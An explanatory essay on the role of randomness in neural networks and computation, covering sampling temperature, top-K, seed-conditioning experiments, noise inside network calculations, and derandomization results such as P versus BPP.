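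Training adds more randomness. The program shuffles the examples and may briefly switch off randomly chosen units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Once training ends, the weights stop changing and keep whatever benefit the noise brought, so a copy of them has the same benefit without any more noise.

In a finished language model, most of the randomness comes from the choice of output, which temperature controls.

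### Temperature

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) explains how the program turns these scores into probabilities. It divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

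Here sᵢ is the score of one token, pᵢ is its probability and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the values of e^(sᵢ/T) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 67%.

| Temperature | Word with score 2 | Word with score 1 | Word with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
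| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

A higher temperature makes the next-word probabilities more even but never changes their order. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the program instead takes the word with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

Otherwise, a random number between 0 and 1 determines which word the model writes. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first word, a number from 0.67 to 0.91, such as 0.80, selects the second, and anything higher selects the third.

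The network computes its scores for the possible next words before a random number is used to pick one, so the random number does not alter those scores. It affects later steps only because the chosen word becomes part of the text the network uses to compute its next scores. A model that answers in a single word therefore does all its computing for that answer without any random numbers. But in a model that writes several pages of reasoning before it answers, an early random choice can redirect everything that follows.

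### Variety and quality

In an example from the University of New Mexico's guide, a model suggested an unconventional name for a cat three times at each of three temperatures. At 0.2 and 0.7, every answer was some version of "Sir Whiskerflame". At 1.4, the answers were SpaghettiOs, Zorblax and Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews.

The guide also describes a harder test, in which Qwen3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was asked for the opening sentence of the worst possible novel. At a temperature of 1.4, one attempt went on for nearly 300 words about a goat, another kept repeating the same phrase, and a third was arguably the best at any temperature. When the model was asked where the Japanese name Kannon comes from, it got the main facts right at every temperature, though one answer at 1.4 put the Sanskrit name in the wrong script. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate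 the effect without measuring its size.

In 2024, Peeperkorn and colleagues measured the relationship between temperature and creativity in language models that are now old. According to the University of New Mexico, they found that higher temperatures were associated with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence. They concluded that temperature influences creativity much less than its reputation suggests.

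Incoherence can rise so quickly because there are a great many unsuitable words, even though each one is very unlikely. If only one word fits the sentence, with a score of 15, and 50,000 unsuitable words each have a score of 0, the model writes an unsuitable word about 1.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, 53% of the time at 1.4, and 97% of the time at 2. Real scores are not this simple, but the problem is common enough that many programs use top-K sampling, which allows only the K highest-scoring tokens. This removes most of the nonsense, but also any good idea that begins with a low-scoring word.

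Temperature therefore determines how far down its list of candidates a model samples, while the network's calculations determine what is on the list and in what order. If the good ideas all have low scores, a high temperature will produce them only along with many bad ones.

### Random text in the input

Engineers can also vary a model's answers by changing its input. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared this with sampling at the output. It is hard to judge whether a model's poem or research idea is original, partly because the model may have seen something similar in its training data, so the team invented four small tasks in which a program could check every answer.

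Two of the tasks involve finding connections, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls combinational creativity. The team's example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear?" The answer, "sneakers", connects shoes with spies. In the sibling task, the model learns about invented parents, each with many children, and then has to name two children followed by the parent they share. Like the riddle's punchline, the parent comes last but has to be chosen first. In the triangle task, the model has to name three points in a network that all connect to one another.

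In the other two tasks, the model must construct something new within a set of rules. It writes a jumbled list of links that, when put in order, must form a closed circle in one task and a single line in the other.

The score in each task is the share of outputs that are correct, not in the training examples, and different from one another. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct. If 300 of those are copies of training examples and another 150 are repeats, 250 remain, and the score is 25%.

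The team's method, seed-conditioning, pairs each training example with an unrelated string of characters. After training, the researchers give the model new strings and collect what it writes. They tried this on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and an 86-million-parameter version of the much older GPT-2.

Even with greedy decoding, the models produced varied and original answers when the strings varied, and longer strings worked better. Gemma scored almost nothing when it relied on temperature without a string, because it kept producing the same few outputs. A fixed string of filler tokens, which allowed extra computation but added no variation, did not help Gemma either.

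The smaller model also did best with random strings, but in the sibling and triangle tasks this advantage depended on top-K sampling with K set to 50. For example, if a family tree has 10 parents with 50 children each, any of 500 names could correctly come first. Without a string, the model's scores for the first name are the same every time, so top-K sampling can only ever pick from the same 50 names. A different string can change the scores and bring other names into the top 50. This does not explain the results for Gemma, because the team did not use top-K sampling with it.

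Nagarajan and colleagues offer two more explanations, which they call speculative. A string may let the network concentrate on one answer, instead of having its scores reflect every possible answer at once. It may also help the network coordinate several decisions before it writes the first word. In the triangle task, the first point is a good choice only if the other two go with it. The team does not understand why meaningless characters work. The strings did not help a diffusion model, which fills in a whole sequence over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The method also requires special training, and it may not work outside small, artificial tasks.

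With greedy decoding, all the variety comes from the differences between the strings, so stored strings would work as well as fresh ones.

The team also found a way to improve the scores without extra noise. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the sibling task, both children are already visible when the model has to predict the parent, so it can learn to look up the parent they share without learning to plan ahead. A model that does this has to learn pair by pair which children belong together. In the imaginary family tree, that means about 25,000 ordered pairs instead of 500 parent-child links.

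Gemma scored up to nearly five times as high in the sibling and triangle tasks when the team trained it to predict several tokens at once. Both this version and the ordinarily trained one received random strings, so the strings cannot explain the difference. The ordinarily trained version failed mostly by copying training examples. Random strings made the answers more varied but did not reduce the copying. Noise seems to have helped these models use what they had learned, but they learned more when the training was better.

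### Noise inside the calculation

A network's noise can also enter during its calculations, as it does in neurons. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes this computational noise from noise in the senses and noise in the response. In one experiment it describes, people combined cues from several tilted patterns to work out which response was correct. A model with noise in the combining step explained almost all of their departures from perfect reasoning, though according to the paper, deterministic calculations might explain them too. This kind of noise grows with the number of cues, whereas noise in the response does not. If each cue adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total error after eight cues has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

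Charles Findling and Valentin Wyart added noise to the computations of artificial networks in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making in artificial neural networks* (2024). They trained the networks to make decisions, then tested them under kinds of uncertainty absent from training. The problems ranged from weighing unreliable clues to reversal learning, in which the better of two options changes without warning. Networks with a moderate amount of noise adapted much as an ideal reasoner would, and so did people on similar problems. Networks that learned with exact calculations did not adapt this way.

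Suppose that in a reversal learning task, one option has paid off 19 times out of 20 and then fails three times in a row. A good decision-maker has to judge whether this is bad luck or a real change. A network trained only on reliable rewards has had no reason to learn the difference. Noise may give it one, because a network whose record of past rewards is noisy has to learn not to overreact to small changes in it.

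Findling and Wyart traced the benefit to two effects. Noise during training led to different weights, and noise after training changed how the network's activity developed. Switching the noise off after training should therefore remove part of the benefit. By contrast, engineers who randomly silence units during training normally stop doing so once training is over.

This is the best evidence here that noise inside a network can make its thinking more flexible, but it concerns good decisions in unfamiliar conditions, not new ideas. It also does not show that a network needs noise to adapt. Engineers could train a noise-free network on many kinds of uncertainty. Today's language models normally have no added noise inside their calculations when people use them, and they can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

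### What coin tosses add to a computer

These experiments compare particular networks. Theorists have asked more generally whether random numbers let a computer do anything it otherwise could not.

Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro answered part of this question in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956). If a machine with a fair coin can compute a function, so can a machine without one. Suppose the machine with the coin tosses it three times and gives the right answer more than half the time. There are only eight possible sequences of tosses, so a deterministic machine can try all eight and take the majority answer. If the number of tosses has no limit, the deterministic machine can keep trying longer sequences until those that lead to one answer have a combined probability of more than half.

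The coin has to be fair, or at least have a bias that a computer could calculate. If the chance of heads were a number whose digits no algorithm could produce, a machine could estimate those digits by tossing the coin repeatedly, and so compute something that no ordinary computer can. Estimating ten binary digits would take roughly a million tosses. The extra power would come from the information in the coin's bias, not just from the randomness of the tosses.

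A series of 100 tosses has more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so trying them all can take a very long time. Randomness might therefore still make computers much faster. Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. If N is prime, then xᴺ − x is a multiple of N for every whole number x. To test 15, a computer might try x = 2, which gives 32,766. That is not a multiple of 15, so the computer has shown that 15 is not prime without finding a factor. A number that isn't prime can still pass for some values of x. For example, 341 is 11 times 31, but it passes with x = 2 and fails with x = 3. Refined versions of the test quickly give near certainty for enormous numbers if the computer picks x at random. In 2002, three Indian computer scientists found a deterministic test that is also fast in the theoretical sense.

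The general question is whether P equals BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any input. Repeating the calculation enough times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error arbitrarily small.

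Many theorists expect the two classes to be equal, partly because of work that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson published in 1994. They showed how to turn a sufficiently hard problem into a pseudorandom generator whose output is good enough for any fast program. If the generator's seeds are short, a deterministic computer can run the program with every seed and take the majority answer. A 20-bit seed, for example, has about a million possible values. But nobody has proved that the hard problems this requires exist.

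Whether P equals BPP still appeared to be an open question in late 2026. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, describe a close variant as the central question in derandomization, the study of how to do without random bits. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026) still assumes that P equals BPP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists mathematics that an unreleased model produced and OpenAI released that month, also has no proof of this among its theoretical computer science results.

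Answers to several related questions this year suggest that computers can do without randomness more often than people knew. In June, five researchers showed how to solve a matching problem, pairing off two groups of people so that everyone gets a willing partner, very quickly on many processors at once without random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, says that finding such a method had been a central problem in derandomization since the 1980s.

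In October, OpenAI released its model's proof of the counterpart of P = BPP for memory rather than time. It applies to machines whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed amount of memory. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the computer-checked proof shows that random bits do not let such machines solve any additional yes-or-no problems.

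Other problems still have a fast method that relies on chance. One is checking whether a complicated algebraic formula always equals zero, as (x + y)² − x² − 2xy − y² does. Multiplying everything out can take far too long, but a computer can put in random numbers for the variables. Any nonzero answer proves that the formula doesn't always equal zero. If the answer is zero and the numbers came from a large enough range, the formula almost certainly always equals zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow still described the fast method as randomized in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, November 2026).

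### One answer or many

All these results are about questions with one right answer. A request for a poem has many good answers, and someone who asks twice may want two different poems. A deterministic network given the same input twice, from the same starting state, will write the same poem.

Computer scientists often treat a randomised program as a deterministic program with a second input. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes such a program as receiving a question and a tape of random bits, which together determine its answer. Seed-conditioning works in the same way, with the random characters as the tape. The number of possible seeds also limits the number of different outputs. A 10-bit seed has 1,024 possible values, so with everything else the same, a network can write at most 1,024 different poems.

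The second input could be something non-random, such as the date, a line from that morning's newspaper or the number of poems the network has written so far. A network given its last ten poems could write an eleventh that differs from them all, even at a temperature of zero. In ordinary use, people word their requests differently and add their own details, so the input varies without anyone arranging it.

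Random numbers are more useful when many copies of a network work on a problem without communicating. A hundred identical deterministic copies would all try the same approach. If each copy picked one of 100 approaches at random, they would try about 63 different approaches on average, because some copies would pick the same one. If an organiser assigned each copy a different approach, they would try all 100. Randomness is a good substitute when nobody can organise the work or list the approaches in advance.

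A machine that tosses coins can also easily produce a sequence that no short deterministic program could produce without input. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 tosses can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. This is the mathematical version of Doyle's point that a pseudorandom sequence contains no more information than its procedure and seed. But a page of random letters is also nearly impossible to shorten, and few people would call it a rich thought. A network that reads newspapers or talks to people also takes in a great deal of information that its program does not contain.

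Karelin and colleagues connect unpredictability with open-endedness, the ability to keep producing new and complex things without limit. They argue that an open-ended system must be unpredictable in a way that no analysis can remove, and they cite work suggesting that undecidability may be necessary. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and his proof was about deterministic machines. So if open-endedness requires this kind of unpredictability, a network can meet that requirement without random numbers.
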